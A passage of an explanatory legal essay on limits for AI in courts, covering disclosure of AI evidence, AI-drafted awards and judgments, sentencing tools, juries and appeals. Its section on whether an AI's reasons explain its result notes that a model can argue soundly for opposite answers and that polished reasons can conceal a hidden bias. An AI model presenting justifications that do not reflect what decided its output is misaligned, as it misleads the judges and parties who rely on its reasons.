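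The National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that many of the best tools are proprietary and that their makers are reluctant to reveal their methods. A court can protect trade secrets by ordering the other side's expert to keep them confidential. If a maker still refuses access, the court should exclude the evidence, because otherwise one party would have to accept a result it cannot test.

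Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has proposed that parties disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). Disclosure should also cover every run, because a party could otherwise repeat a prompt many times and file only the most favorable answer.

Critics of Rule 707 warn that the need for expensive experts would favour rich litigants. It would make it harder for a poor party to offer AI evidence. But without any test for such evidence, a poor party would also struggle to challenge a rich opponent's AI evidence. A neutral expert whom the court appoints and pays could help in both situations.

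The same principle should apply when the judge uses AI herself. If she asks a model whether the joiner's emails support the bookshop's account, the answer is like an expert report that only she has read. Judges may object that disclosing every question would expose their private thinking. The duty to disclose could cover only the factual outputs a judge relies on, such as summaries, chronologies and translations, and leave out her exploratory questions about the law.

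### Stricter limits in criminal trials

| Use of AI | Who could notice a mistake | Limit in a civil case | Limit in a criminal trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | People who were at the hearing | Both sides get the text and recording; the court checks random passages | A person also checks every passage that matters to an appeal |
| Interpretation | Someone who speaks both languages | AI for evidence only if it is uncontested and both sides agree | A qualified human interpreter for all evidence |
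| Summaries | The party whose point is missing | Both sides can correct the summary before the judge relies on it | The judge also reads the original before any decision about a witness |
| Searching files | Someone who has seen the whole file | Both sides can run their own searches | The defence can search unused material; a prosecutor answers for what is missing |
| Lie detection | Usually nobody | No role in findings on credibility | No role in findings on credibility |
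| AI output as evidence | An expert with access to the system | Proof of reliability and access for the other side | For prosecution evidence, an expert must also testify in person |

The criminal limits are stricter because more is at stake and the state usually has more money and better access to the technology. American defendants also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. Furman describes *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that an expert could not tell the jury what an absent analyst's report said about a drug test. The analyst was a person, so the ruling may not extend to a program, but a defendant has a similar problem when nobody in court can answer questions about how the program reached its result.

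Strict rules can also keep out good evidence. This is a reason to apply the strictest rules only to the prosecution, since the defence needs only to raise a reasonable doubt. *Consultation Reponse to Sir Brian Leveson’s Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2025) suggests using exercises such as mock trials to study the reliability of AI evidence before it becomes common. Such exercises could also test whether jurors understand what an error rate means.

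Jurors could easily misunderstand an error rate. Suppose a facial recognition system wrongly matches one innocent person in 10,000. If the police compare an image from a robbery with 500,000 photographs, they should expect about 50 false matches. Even if the system also matches the robber's photograph, the chance that any particular match is the robber is only about 2 per cent, without other evidence. The prosecution should therefore have to disclose how many photographs the system searched as well as its error rate, and a match alone should never be enough for a conviction.

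## What limits suit verdicts, sentences and written reasons?

Several institutions have built AI systems that draft all or part of an award or ruling for a human to approve. One important difference is whether the human chooses the result before or after the AI writes anything.

### Systems that draft decisions

The American Arbitration Association and its international division launched an AI arbitrator for documents-only construction disputes in November 2025 (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Both parties have to opt in. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards.

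AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator* describes a procedure in which the AI summarises the claims, the exhibits and the law, and the parties correct the summaries. The AI then analyses the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can give it feedback. Finally, it drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they can check how it restates their arguments but not how it weighs them. The losing party also cannot tell whether the arbitrator changed the draft before signing it.

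The association says that cases finish 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost at least 35 per cent less. These figures are hard to assess because the association does not say how many cases the system has handled or how often arbitrators change the drafts. It also does not state a maximum claim value on the same page, and Vos was unsure whether the limit was $25,000 or $50,000. Akin's *International Arbitration* reports plans to extend the service to other industries and larger claims in 2026.

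The association also sells a Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI arbitrator to show a party, before filing, how an arbitrator might analyse its case. A party could use this to find out which version of its argument gets the most favourable analysis from the system that might later draft the award. Both sides should at least have equal access to the simulator.

Frankfurt's local court, which receives about 15,000 air-passenger claims a year, tried a tool called Frauke that drafts after the judge decides. According to the Brandenburg Ministry of Justice's *Hessen und Brandenburg kooperieren beim KI-Projekt „FraUKe“* (2023), the judge first selects the type of case, such as bad weather, and whether the claim succeeds. Frauke then takes the flight details from the claim and assembles a draft of the facts and reasons from standard passages, all of which the judge can edit.

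Frauke never became a routine part of the court's work. The presidents of Germany's higher courts describe it in *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026* (2026) as a completed project that produced a demonstration version in 2022. Hesse, the state where Frankfurt lies, has since joined MAKI, a project that uses language models to summarise and compare the documents in mass claims. A court in Erding plans to have software draft judgments in some air-passenger cases.

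Taiwan planned something similar for criminal cases. Taipei Times (2023) reported that criminal judges' monthly caseload had grown from 56.1 cases in 2013 to 59.67 in 2022. The increase was only about 6 per cent, but a quarter of the cases were for drunk driving, so much of the writing was repetitive. The developers trained a language model on rulings from 1996 to 2021, so a judge would have had to notice any later change in the law herself.

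Winkler Partners' *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting* says that the pilot was to cover drunk driving and assisting fraud, and that judges would still determine the facts, the law and the sentence. In September, lawyers' and reform groups asked the Judicial Yuan, which runs the courts, to first explain how it would prevent wrong and biased rulings (Taipei Times, 2023). The Judicial Yuan then said it was drafting guidelines and reconsidering the launch date. Liu's master's thesis, *The Limits of Generative AI in the Drafting of Judicial Documents* (2026), records that the Judicial Yuan suspended the system.

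### What a judge does by giving reasons

Writing reasons makes a judge test her own decision. Suppose she intends to order a bookshop to pay a joiner in full because its owner complained too late, after nine days. When she tries to explain why that was too long for someone who spent eight of those days in hospital, she may find that she can't, and change her mind. Her reasons also bind her to some extent, because if she treats nine days as too late here, she will have to explain why she accepts nine days in a later case.

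Written reasons also help the bookshop understand why it lost and decide whether an appeal is worth the cost, and they let a higher court find mistakes. An AI's draft can do much of this. But if the judge only reads the draft instead of writing the reasons herself, she may never discover that her result is hard to justify. If the AI writes the draft after she has chosen the result, as with Frauke, its smooth explanation could even hide the difficulty.

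The European Court of Human Rights treats giving reasons as part of a fair trial, but its minimum standard is modest. Judges must address the arguments that could decide the case, and how much they must write depends on the circumstances. A competent AI draft could meet this standard, so the standard does little to limit delegation to AI.

The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues for a stricter limit in an article presented in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). On this view, a court has authority to bind the parties only if a human judge has written, and can defend, a justification that is specific to the case and open to review. De Oliveira argues that statistical systems cannot supply this justification, however accurate they are on average, because their outputs rest on correlations. AI may therefore support a decision,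 but a human's reasoning must give the judgment its legal force.

Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even if an AI could accurately predict what a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from factors such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, which are not the kind of rationale a valid decision needs.

The claim about correlations is the weaker part of De Oliveira's argument. A language model's draft can discuss the nine days, the hospital stay and the purpose of the rule, which makes it as specific as many human judgments. If its reasons are sound, they remain sound however the system produced them. The requirement that a human be able to defend the reasons is more persuasive, because somebody has to take responsibility for using the state's power against the bookshop.

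It is less clear that the human must also have written the reasons. Judges have long signed drafts by their law clerks. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a judgment in which 321 of 368 paragraphs came almost word for word from the claimants' submissions. It held that copying alone did not make the judgment invalid. The test was whether a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not put his mind to the issues.

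That ruling only partly supports letting judges adopt an AI's words, because the hospital had seen the claimants' submissions and could answer them, whereas parties usually don't see an AI's draft. A clerk's draft is also private, but the judge can discuss the case with the clerk beforehand.

Some scholars would accept less than real adoption. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses law professor Adam Samaha's argument that rubber-stamping can sometimes be a sensible way for overworked officials to reach decent decisions at a tolerable cost. It contrasts this with the idea that thinking is a duty an official cannot delegate. Samaha's argument may suit routine administrative decisions, but it fits badly with a rule that a judge must decide. If a legislature thinks a type of case does not need a judge to think about it, it should openly authorise automated decisions instead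 of asking judges to sign them.

A sensible version of De Oliveira's limit would let an AI supply the wording as long as the judge has worked through the issues and can defend each step that matters to the result.

### Whether an AI's reasons explain its result

An AI's draft can contain a good justification, showing that the evidence and the law support a result, without revealing what caused the model to produce that result. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, for example, the same model could argue soundly for opposite answers.

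*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* accepts that a legal explanation concerns the justifications for a decision and not its physical causes. Critics reply that the reasons that moved the decision-maker also matter in law. Both views are partly right. An appeal court can correct a misreading of a contract without knowing how the judge's mind works. But if a judge or an AI held the bookshop owner's nationality against her, excellent reasons about late complaints would only conceal that bias.

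A court can at least test whether an AI's stated reason decided the case. Suppose the AI writes in a draft that the bookshop loses because its owner waited nine days. The tester changes the delay to one day, leaves everything else alone and runs the case again several times. If the bookshop still loses and the draft contains no other sufficient ground, the delay probably did not decide the case. Changing a fact missing from the draft, such as the owner's nationality, can show whether the AI's reasons left out a fact that affected the outcome.

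These tests do not show everything that influenced the result, since nobody can test every fact. Courts should use them to approve a system and to investigate suspicious decisions, because repeating them for every invoice claim would cost too much.

### Two rulings issued without the usual review

Judges can miss errors in drafts prepared with AI, as happened with the two American rulings withdrawn in July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* reports that an intern for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey used ChatGPT for legal research, and that a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who were not in the case and attributed invented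 quotations to defendants.

Reuters' *2 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that neither ruling went through the judge's usual review before it came out. The cases therefore show that the parties cannot treat a published ruling as proof that anyone checked it, but they do not show how many mistakes a careful judge would catch. A rule requiring human review needs a technical barrier that stops the court's system from issuing a ruling until the judge confirms that she has reviewed the final version.

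Wingate later required a second reviewer and printed copies of the cited cases. These checks should catch invented precedents, but not omissions such as the bookshop owner's missing complaint.

The danger also exists when a judge doesn't use AI. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that a Georgia appeal court overturned a decision in a divorce case because the trial judge's order relied on fake precedents. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. The article also quotes Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal judge, on why such mistakes are worse when judges make them, "When judges do it, it becomes the law." In *AI in Chambers* (2025), Schlegel offers other judges a framework for drafting with generative AI while keeping their independent judgment.

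### Sentencing

The best-known American ruling on AI in sentencing is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

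The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider the scores but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to explain what else supported their sentences. Reports containing the scores also had to carry warnings, including that the method was secret and that some studies suggested the tool might rate minority offenders as higher risk than it should. Loomis could check the personal information that went into his score but not how much weight each item had.

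The ruling relied heavily on the assumption that judges who read a warning could give the score the right weight. Later research has made this kind of assumption harder to accept. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. In two sentencing appeals in 2018, the Iowa Supreme Court left the constitutional question about risk scores undecided because the defendants had not raised it at trial.

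The Supreme Court of Canada was more demanding that year in *Ewert v. Canada*, though the case concerned decisions about prisoners rather than sentencing. The court held that the prison service had breached its statutory duty to use accurate information by relying on risk tools without checking whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners. Requiring the authority to prove that a tool works for the people it assesses is a better limit than a warning, because a judge who is warned that a tool may be biased still does not know how much to adjust the score.

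A risk score estimates what a person may do, but a sentence also reflects what the person did and deserves. Chinese sentencing tools come closer to the judge's whole task. Shanghai's "206 System" checks the evidence in criminal files and can suggest a sentence based on earlier cases. Vos notes that the Chinese model keeps a human in the loop, but questions how carefully judges will check its advice once they trust it.

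Ho (2025), in *Judges and Algorithms*, compares sentencing systems in the United States, Malaysia and China and concludes that they can make sentences more consistent and courts more efficient, but may also reduce judges' discretion and independence. Sentences can become more consistent without becoming fairer. Suppose judges would give between 4 and 12 months for similar thefts, with an average of 8, and a tool displays the average. If every judge moves halfway towards it, the range shrinks to between 6 and 10 months. If new judges learn that range as normal and do the same, it shrinks to between 7 and 9, but the average is still 8 months, even if that was too harsh from the start.

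A court could reduce this effect by showing the judge the range of past sentences, with the reasons for the high and low ones, instead of one recommended figure. The judge should record a provisional sentence before seeing them, and the defence should see the same cases so that it can point out how they differ from the defendant's. No tool should produce the final figure, because "most judges gave eight months" does not explain why this defendant deserves eight months.

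### Juries

Jurors decide guilt without giving reasons. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted this as long as the accused can understand the verdict, for instance from the indictment and precise questions put to the jury. This exception would not apply to an AI that convicted without reasons. People accept an unexplained verdict from a jury partly because ordinary citizens have heard the evidence and had to agree among themselves. A jury can also acquit someone out of conscience when the law supports a conviction, and the prosecution usually can't appeal.

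Running a model twelve times would not reproduce a jury. If each of twelve jurors had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking an innocent defendant guilty, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of all twelve making that mistake would be one in a trillion. Real jurors hear the same misleading evidence and influence one another, so the true risk is far higher. But copies of one model also share their training, so evidence that misleads one copy will probably mislead most of them.

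AI advice to a human jury is harder to supervise than AI advice to a judge. A court can log what a judge opened and compare her provisional view with her final judgment, but jury deliberations are secret. In England, jurors commit an offence if they research their case during the trial, and usually also if they reveal what they said in the jury room. American courts generally refuse to hear jurors' evidence about their deliberations when someone challenges a verdict, with exceptions such as evidence that improper outside information reached the jury. Measuring how often real juries defer to AI advice is therefore nearly impossible.

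For juries, the limit should be on which tasks AI may do. Jurors should receive no AI advice on guilt or a witness's credibility, and no AI summary of the evidence. If they want to hear part of the testimony again, software can help court staff find the passage, but the judge should read it or play it in open court, where both sides can object.

Mixed panels of citizens and professional judges also need attention, because a citizen who has never sentenced anyone may lean on a computer's figure more than an experienced judge would. Taiwan launched an AI sentencing information system for such trials in February 2023. In *人工智慧時代的司法韌性* (2026), an article on the resilience of courts, National Taiwan University law professor Su Kai-ping warns that AI in the country's sentencing system may conflict with due process, equality and proportionate punishment.

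### Limits for different decisions

Liu proposes a traffic-light model for court documents. Generative AI may play no part in red tasks, which include finding facts, applying the law and forming the judge's conviction. Yellow tasks need human review, a traceable output and a ban on entering non-public material. Green tasks are routine enforcement documents, which a human still confirms. The colours are clear instructions for staff, but they are based on how close a document is to the core of judging rather than on how much harm a mistake would do, and even a routine enforcement document can lead to a family losing its home.

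The limits below also take into account what the losing party stands to lose.

| Decision | What AI may do | What a human must do |
|---|---|---|
| Damages under a fixed formula | Calculate and draft; issue the order if a law allows it and both parties agree | Decide any dispute about liability or the figures |
| Contested civil liability | Draft reasons after the judge has recorded a result and her main ground | Read the decisive evidence and adopt or rewrite the reasons |
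| Loss of children or home | Organise the file; check citations and calculations | Find the facts, decide and write the reasons |
| Criminal sentence | Show comparable cases after the judge has recorded a provisional sentence | Choose the sentence and explain it |
| Criminal guilt | Check a judge's finished text for clerical errors | Everything else |

Vos expects machine decisions to begin with largely algorithmic questions such as personal injury damages and share valuations. He thinks people will quite likely accept machine-enabled resolution of small disputes at first instance, because it is cheaper. He points to eBay, which handles 60 million disputes a year, 90 per cent of them reportedly without human intervention. That is good evidence that people will use automated dispute resolution, but weaker evidence that they would accept it from a court.

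His prediction is plausible, but small disputes are not the same as formula-based ones. If an injured worker has lost 10,000 euros a year and the law prescribes a multiplier of 20, software can easily calculate that the employer owes 200,000 euros, even though the claim is large. Deciding whether she would have been promoted without the accident takes judgement, even if only a few hundred euros depend on it. In air-passenger claims, too, the compensation is easy to look up, but a judge may have to decide whether bad weather excuses the airline.

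Under strict limits, a parent may wait longer to see a child because the judge has to write every page herself. If good experiments showed that judges with AI drafts made fewer serious mistakes in such cases, the table's ban on AI drafting would be hard to defend on grounds of accuracy, and legislators should reconsider it. Criminal guilt is different because a conviction also condemns a person on the community's behalf, and a lower error rate would not settle whether a machine may do that.

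### Conditions for using drafts

Where a court allows AI drafts, the judge should record the result and her main reason for it before the system writes anything. Choosing "claim succeeds" from a menu, as in Frauke, takes seconds and does not show that she has read the file. Two sentences explaining whether the bookshop's complaint was in time, and why, would be better evidence and still take far less time than a full judgment.

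The order alone does not prevent mistakes, since a system will write a polished defence of even a hasty decision. The software should therefore show the judge the losing side's best argument, with links to the supporting documents, before she approves the reasons. If she can't answer that argument, she should reconsider the result.

A court can also work out the catch rate it needs. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, s the share of correct drafts that judges spoil, and r the highest acceptable share of wrong final decisions. Rearranging the formula for the residual error rate gives the minimum catch rate:

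c ≥ 1 − [r − (1 − e)s] / e

Suppose 4 per cent of drafts are wrong and the court will tolerate wrong decisions in 1 per cent of cases. Judges must then catch 75 per cent of the wrong drafts if they never make a correct one wrong, or 87 per cent if they do so with one correct draft in 200. If the limit were 0.1 per cent, which might suit evictions, they would have to catch 97.5 per cent and never make a correct draft wrong. People caught about 40 per cent of errors in the experiment on explanations. Judges may do much better, but a court should measure how many errors its judges catch before relying on them to correct drafts.

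The formula sets no minimum catch rate when the drafts' error rate is already below the limit. If 0.5 per cent of drafts are wrong and the court accepts 1 per cent, the judge could sign them all unread and still meet the target. A catch rate can therefore protect accuracy without ensuring that the judge makes the decision herself, so the rule that she must decide and be able to defend her reasons has to apply separately.

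Finally, the judge should disclose in the judgment which parts an AI drafted and whether she had recorded her view beforehand. Some scholars would also require a technical explanation of how the system works, but the bookshop would probably learn more from being told that the AI wrote the paragraph about its late complaint.

Judges may fear that disclosure will encourage appeals based only on dislike of AI. The law can provide that using a permitted tool is not by itself a ground of appeal. The court should still keep the draft and the judge's provisional view, and release them to a higher court if the losing party identifies a serious error that suggests nobody reviewed the text. The judge's personal notes could stay private.

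## Can appeal to a human make an AI decision acceptable?

A state that doubts whether an AI can be an independent tribunal could still let it decide cases first and allow anyone who objects to appeal to a human judge. Lord Sales outlined such a model in November 2026. Hilborne reports that he suggested it could be used for regulatory, planning and welfare decisions and low-value civil disputes, and distinguished these from serious criminal cases. According to *AI искове, AI съдия*, a Bulgarian news report on his remarks, Sales thinks people using AI to write claims are already causing a "tsunami" of cases, and that courts may need AI to cope with it.

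The English judges' rule that AI must not determine the outcome of a case would stop a court from letting AI decide small claims, but not a welfare office from using AI for its first decisions, because officials make those rather than judges. Legal Cheek reports that a central steering group, which includes the lead judge for AI, Sir Colin Birss, now has sole oversight of the judiciary's AI pilots.

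### What Strasbourg requires of the reviewing court

Sales relies on cases about officials and professional bodies. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2024) explains that a body that does not meet the requirements of Article 6 may still decide on someone's civil rights if a court with "full jurisdiction" can review the decision. Such a court must be able to examine every question of fact and law relevant to the dispute. It must address the party's arguments point by point and give reasons for rejecting them. If the party is right, the court must be able to quash the decision and either make a new one or send the case back.

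The Strasbourg court applies this rule flexibly in specialised fields. It considers what the decision was about, how fair the first procedure was, and what the party is complaining about. In *Bryan v. the United Kingdom* (1995), a planning inspector found that buildings Bryan had put up looked like houses rather than barns. Bryan challenged the inspector's judgements about planning policy, not that finding, and the Strasbourg court accepted that a limited review was enough.

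The European Court of Human Rights' *Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom* (2006) shows the limit of that flexibility. Tiga Tsfayo, who had come from Ethiopia to seek asylum and spoke poor English, did not renew her housing benefit in time and lost £860. She could recover it only if she had "good cause" for the delay. Her explanation went to a review board of councillors from the council that would have to pay, and they didn't believe it. Central government normally refunded councils 95 per cent of housing benefit but only 50 per cent on late claims like hers, so accepting her explanation would have cost the council about £430.

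The High Court could overturn a finding that had no evidence behind it, but it could not rehear the applicant's evidence and judge her honesty for itself. The Strasbourg court found a violation because no independent tribunal could decide the central question.

The bookshop owner who complained late because she was in hospital is in a similar position. If an AI rejects her explanation, an appeal limited to whether it had some evidence for doing so is not enough. The problem would be worse if the system's owner had an interest in the result, as a ministry does when its own software refuses benefits. In an earlier English case about the same kind of board, Mr Justice Moses observed that a decision-maker's connection to one party may influence its findings without showing in its written reasons. An AI's bias towards the ministry could be just as hard to see.

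Courts review planning decisions more lightly partly because an experienced official who answers to an elected body has weighed the public interest. An AI might know the planning rules better than any official, but it doesn't answer to voters, so the lighter review that seems to make planning a better fit for Sales's model is harder to justify. AI is better suited to simple questions of fact, but the reviewing court has to examine those most closely. The case law therefore supports Sales's model mainly where a judge can hear the disputed facts again.

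### Claims between private parties

Low-value civil claims are harder to fit into this case law. The Strasbourg court in *Tsfayo* quoted Lord Hoffmann, a British law lord, as saying that criminal guilt and disputes over private rights belong to the courts, even if administrators could decide them more cheaply. He added that an appeal does not make up for a first decision-maker who lacks independence.

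In *De Cubber v Belgium* (1984), a judge on a Belgian criminal court had earlier acted as investigating judge in the same case. Belgium argued that the criminal court did not have to satisfy Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights as long as the accused could appeal to a court that did. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this argument.

An appeal could perhaps repair the defect. In *De Cubber v. Belgium*, the European Court of Human Rights noted that the appeal court had not quashed the whole conviction on the ground of the first court's composition. This suggests that a court might comply with Article 6 by setting aside an AI's decision and starting again whenever a party asks. The European Court also accepts that efficiency can justify a first decision by a body, even a judicial one, that does not meet Article 6 in every respect. But lack of independence is a more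 serious defect than most, so using Sales's model for the joiner's claim would be legally risky without a valid waiver from both parties.

### The agentic referee

In *The agentic referee*, California judge Schwartz (2026) suggests that an AI make the first proposal and a judge decide whatever the parties dispute. Her example is discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions. One motion can involve hundreds of requests, and the first available hearing date in the civil department where Schwartz sat until recently was more than four months away.

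Both parties would have to agree to use the system. It would read the same papers as the judge, rely on nothing else, and propose a reasoned ruling on each request. Both sides would see exactly what it wrote. Either could object to any part, and the judge would then decide that part independently. Schwartz excludes the most serious sanctions, such as ending a party's case, and limits the procedure to parties with lawyers of roughly equal capacity.

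This has two advantages over Sales's model. People face an AI decision only if they have agreed to it, and an objection leads to a new decision by a judge rather than a search for mistakes in the old one. The parties also check the AI's work, which they have a strong incentive to do. If the AI rules on 200 requests and the parties object to 12, the judge can give those 12 the time she would otherwise have spread over all 200.

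The other 188 rulings would presumably take effect without a judge reviewing them. Schwartz argues that testing the system in advance and letting both sides object could count as the "reasonable steps" that California expects courts to take to verify AI material. She points out that most of the time saved would disappear if a judge had to verify every ruling first. California already lets parties agree to have a human referee decide, so the main uncertainty is whether the parties' failure to object is good evidence that a ruling is right. It often will be when both sides have well-paid legal teams, though they may also let a mistake pass because arguing about it costs more than the document is worth.

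The judge's decision on the 12 objections may not be fully independent either, since she has read the AI's proposal. A court could use the Dane County design to test this, hiding the proposal from the judge in a random half of objections.

### A fresh hearing or a search for errors

In a fresh hearing, which American lawyers call *de novo* review, the judge decides the case as if nobody had decided it before. In a review for error, the judge asks only whether the first decision was unlawful, unfair or unsupported by evidence. English homelessness law uses review for error. Under the scheme that the UK Supreme Court considered in *Tomlinson and others (FC) v Birmingham City Council*, the county court may not make fresh findings of fact and must accept the housing officer's conclusions about who is telling the truth.

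Suppose 50 people appeal against an AI's findings, and a judge who heard the evidence herself would disagree with the AI every time. In 30 of these cases, the AI's finding has some evidence behind it. A fresh hearing would overturn all 50 findings, but a review for error would overturn only the 20 that have no evidence behind them. In the other 30 cases, the judge has to accept the AI's finding, even though she would have believed the person appealing if she had decided the case first.

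The Strasbourg court nevertheless upheld the homelessness scheme in *Fazia Ali v. the United Kingdom* (2015), because the council had already investigated the facts thoroughly. According to Irish Legal News' *No violation of article 6 after council refuses homeless woman housing*, a more senior officer who had not taken part in the original decision had to review it, consider what the applicant said, give reasons for a refusal and tell her she could go to court. A welfare agency that used AI could copy these safeguards by having an experienced human officer review the AI's decisions before any appeal to a court. The officer would have to look at the facts again, since only approving the AI's reasons would do little to justify a lighter review by the court.

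### Why most mistakes would survive

Even the best appeal helps only the people who use it. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. If 10 per cent of the wronged parties appeal and every one of them wins, the court corrects 50 of the 500 mistakes and leaves 450. Let e be the share of AI decisions that are wrong, a the share of wronged parties who appeal, and w the share of those appeals that succeed. If no appeal spoils a correct decision, the residual error rate is:

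R = e(1 − aw)

Here R is 0.05 × (1 − 0.1), or 4.5 per cent, so even a perfect appeal court lowers the error rate by only half a percentage point. Lowering it to 1 per cent would require 80 per cent of wronged parties to appeal and win. If only 10 per cent appeal, meeting the 1 per cent target requires an AI that is wrong in no more than about 1.1 per cent of cases. The AI therefore has to be almost as accurate as the final decisions are meant to be, and a right of appeal does not justify accepting a much less accurate system.

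A court can raise the share of people who appeal by refunding the fee to those who win, or by charging no fee at all. Suppose a wrong decision costs someone 150 euros, the appeal fee is 100 euros, and she thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of winning. She would expect to recover 90 euros on average, so appealing would lose her 10 euros. If the court refunds the fee to winners, she has a 40 per cent chance of paying it, and appealing would gain her 50 euros on average. Free appeals would attract even more people, including some with no case, so the court would need enough judges to hear them.

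Deadlines matter as much as fees. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation where a Russian court started the appeal period when the registry drew up the full decision, rather than when the appellant could read it. It also found French courts too formalistic for insisting on electronic filing despite the practical obstacles one appellant faced. An AI can issue a decision within minutes and send it to an account that the losing party never opens. The time limit should start when that party can read the decision, and people should be able to appeal on paper or by telephone.

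The decision also must not take effect while the appeal is pending if its effects are hard to reverse. In two Swiss cases, an authority's decision took effect before the fathers could go to court, which allowed their children to leave the country with their mothers. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation. If an AI ordered someone's housing benefit to be stopped, they could similarly lose their flat before a judge heard the appeal.

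People without lawyers are the least likely to reach a human through an appeal. Tsfayo lost her benefit because she did not understand the system. After the High Court rejected her case, the authorities refused her legal aid, so she could not appeal. A human should therefore review decisions against unrepresented people who stand to lose their home or basic income, even if they do not object.

For other decisions, the court could check a random sample whether or not anyone appeals. In a sample of 500 from the 10,000, about 25 decisions would be wrong, and in 22 or 23 of those the wronged party would not have appealed. Correcting 25 mistakes does little, but the sample can reveal a common cause. Suppose 15 of the 25 arose because the AI read 4/11 as 11 April instead of 4 November. The court could then search all 10,000 decisions for that mistake and expect to find about 300, six times as many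 as appeals would correct.

Reopening old decisions makes it harder for people to rely on a final judgment. In a welfare case, the other side is the state, which can afford to pay a late correction. In the private claim, the joiner may already have spent the 3,200 euros. Private claims should therefore be sampled before the decision becomes final.

| Decision | Could an AI decide first? | What a human court should offer |
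|---|---|---|
| Welfare claim with a disputed fact | Yes, if a law allows it and payments continue during an appeal | A free fresh hearing at which the claimant can testify |
| Private claim such as the joiner's | Only if a law allows it and both parties freely agree | A fresh hearing on any point that either side disputes |
| Planning and other policy decisions | No, but it could advise an accountable official | Review of legality, fairness and rationality |
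| Criminal guilt or detention | No | An ordinary appeal against the human decision |

### Suing the judge

A party who suspects that an AI decided the case might try to sue the judge instead of appealing. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, Phillips did so after a Nevada state judge denied five of his motions together in his divorce case. Yona's *No Can Sue* explains that the judge had called the motions frivolous because they lacked a required heading. Phillips said the heading was there but not in capital letters, and he took this as proof that an AI had read the motions and that the judge had checked nothing.

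On 12 August 2026, a federal court dismissed Phillips's suit against a judge because judges have absolute immunity from such suits. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* (Berman, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that immunity fails only if the act was not judicial or the judge clearly had no jurisdiction at all. Phillips argued that a ruling made wholly by AI met both conditions. The court answered that issuing a ruling in a pending case is a normal judicial function, and that he had cited no authority for his claim about jurisdiction.

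The court did not find that the judge had used AI, and Berman notes that nothing in the decision supports the allegation. The court also did not decide whether relying entirely on AI would be lawful, as Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out. The case was also a poor test because, according to the US District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), it was at least the tenth federal suit Phillips had brought over his state proceedings, and none had succeeded.

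Judicial immunity is justified because losing parties could otherwise pressure judges by suing them. But it leaves an appeal or a similar request to a higher court as a party's main remedy, and both require knowing what went wrong. Even appeal judges may not know whether AI played a part in a decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes a federal appeal court's remarks about a trial judge who had told a newspaper that he used AI in a Texas election case. The appeal court could not tell whether he meant the case under appeal. Lower courts that keep automatic records of AI use, as Brazil's must, should therefore send them to the higher court with the case file.

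### When the appeal court uses AI too

Chief Justice John Roberts predicted in 2023 that AI would affect judicial work, particularly at trial level (Browning, 2025, *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?*). But if AI makes first decisions cheap and plentiful, appeals will multiply, and appeal judges will also want help from AI. If they use the model that made the first decision, it may repeat any mistake it made.

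Suppose the judges hearing the 50 appeals in the example follow advice from the model that made the original mistakes, and it repeats 80 per cent of them. The judges would then correct 10 mistakes instead of 50, leaving 490 of the original 500. If they instead followed a system that erred in 5 per cent of cases, with errors unrelated to the first system's, they would correct 47 or 48. The 80 per cent figure is invented, and courts seem not to have published a real one. A court could measure the real rate by giving the appeal system closed cases that the first system got wrong and counting how often it makes the same mistake. Buying the appeal system from a second supplier should help, though two models trained on much the same text may still share some errors.

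Shared errors can also prevent appeals. If the bookshop owner asks a chatbot whether the decision against her is right, and the chatbot runs on the same model that made the decision, she may get a confident yes and give up. In the Bulgarian report, Sales warns that reliance on AI could expose the whole legal system to the technology's biases, including those from its training data. Appeals normally protect against such biases because a different person looks at the case.

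Strasbourg case law also limits how far an appeal court can rely on AI. In *Chevrol v. France* (2003), France's highest administrative court had to follow a minister's opinion on whether a treaty applied, and the parties could not challenge that opinion. The Strasbourg court held that the French court therefore lacked full jurisdiction. An appeal court that had to accept an AI's findings would probably lack full jurisdiction for the same reason. If the court could reject the findings but never did, it would comply formally, but its deference rate would reveal the problem.

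Appeal judges, like trial judges, should therefore record a provisional view first, and they should not use the model that made the original decision. Humans should also decide some cases in every field from the start, because otherwise appeal judges might never have decided such a case themselves.
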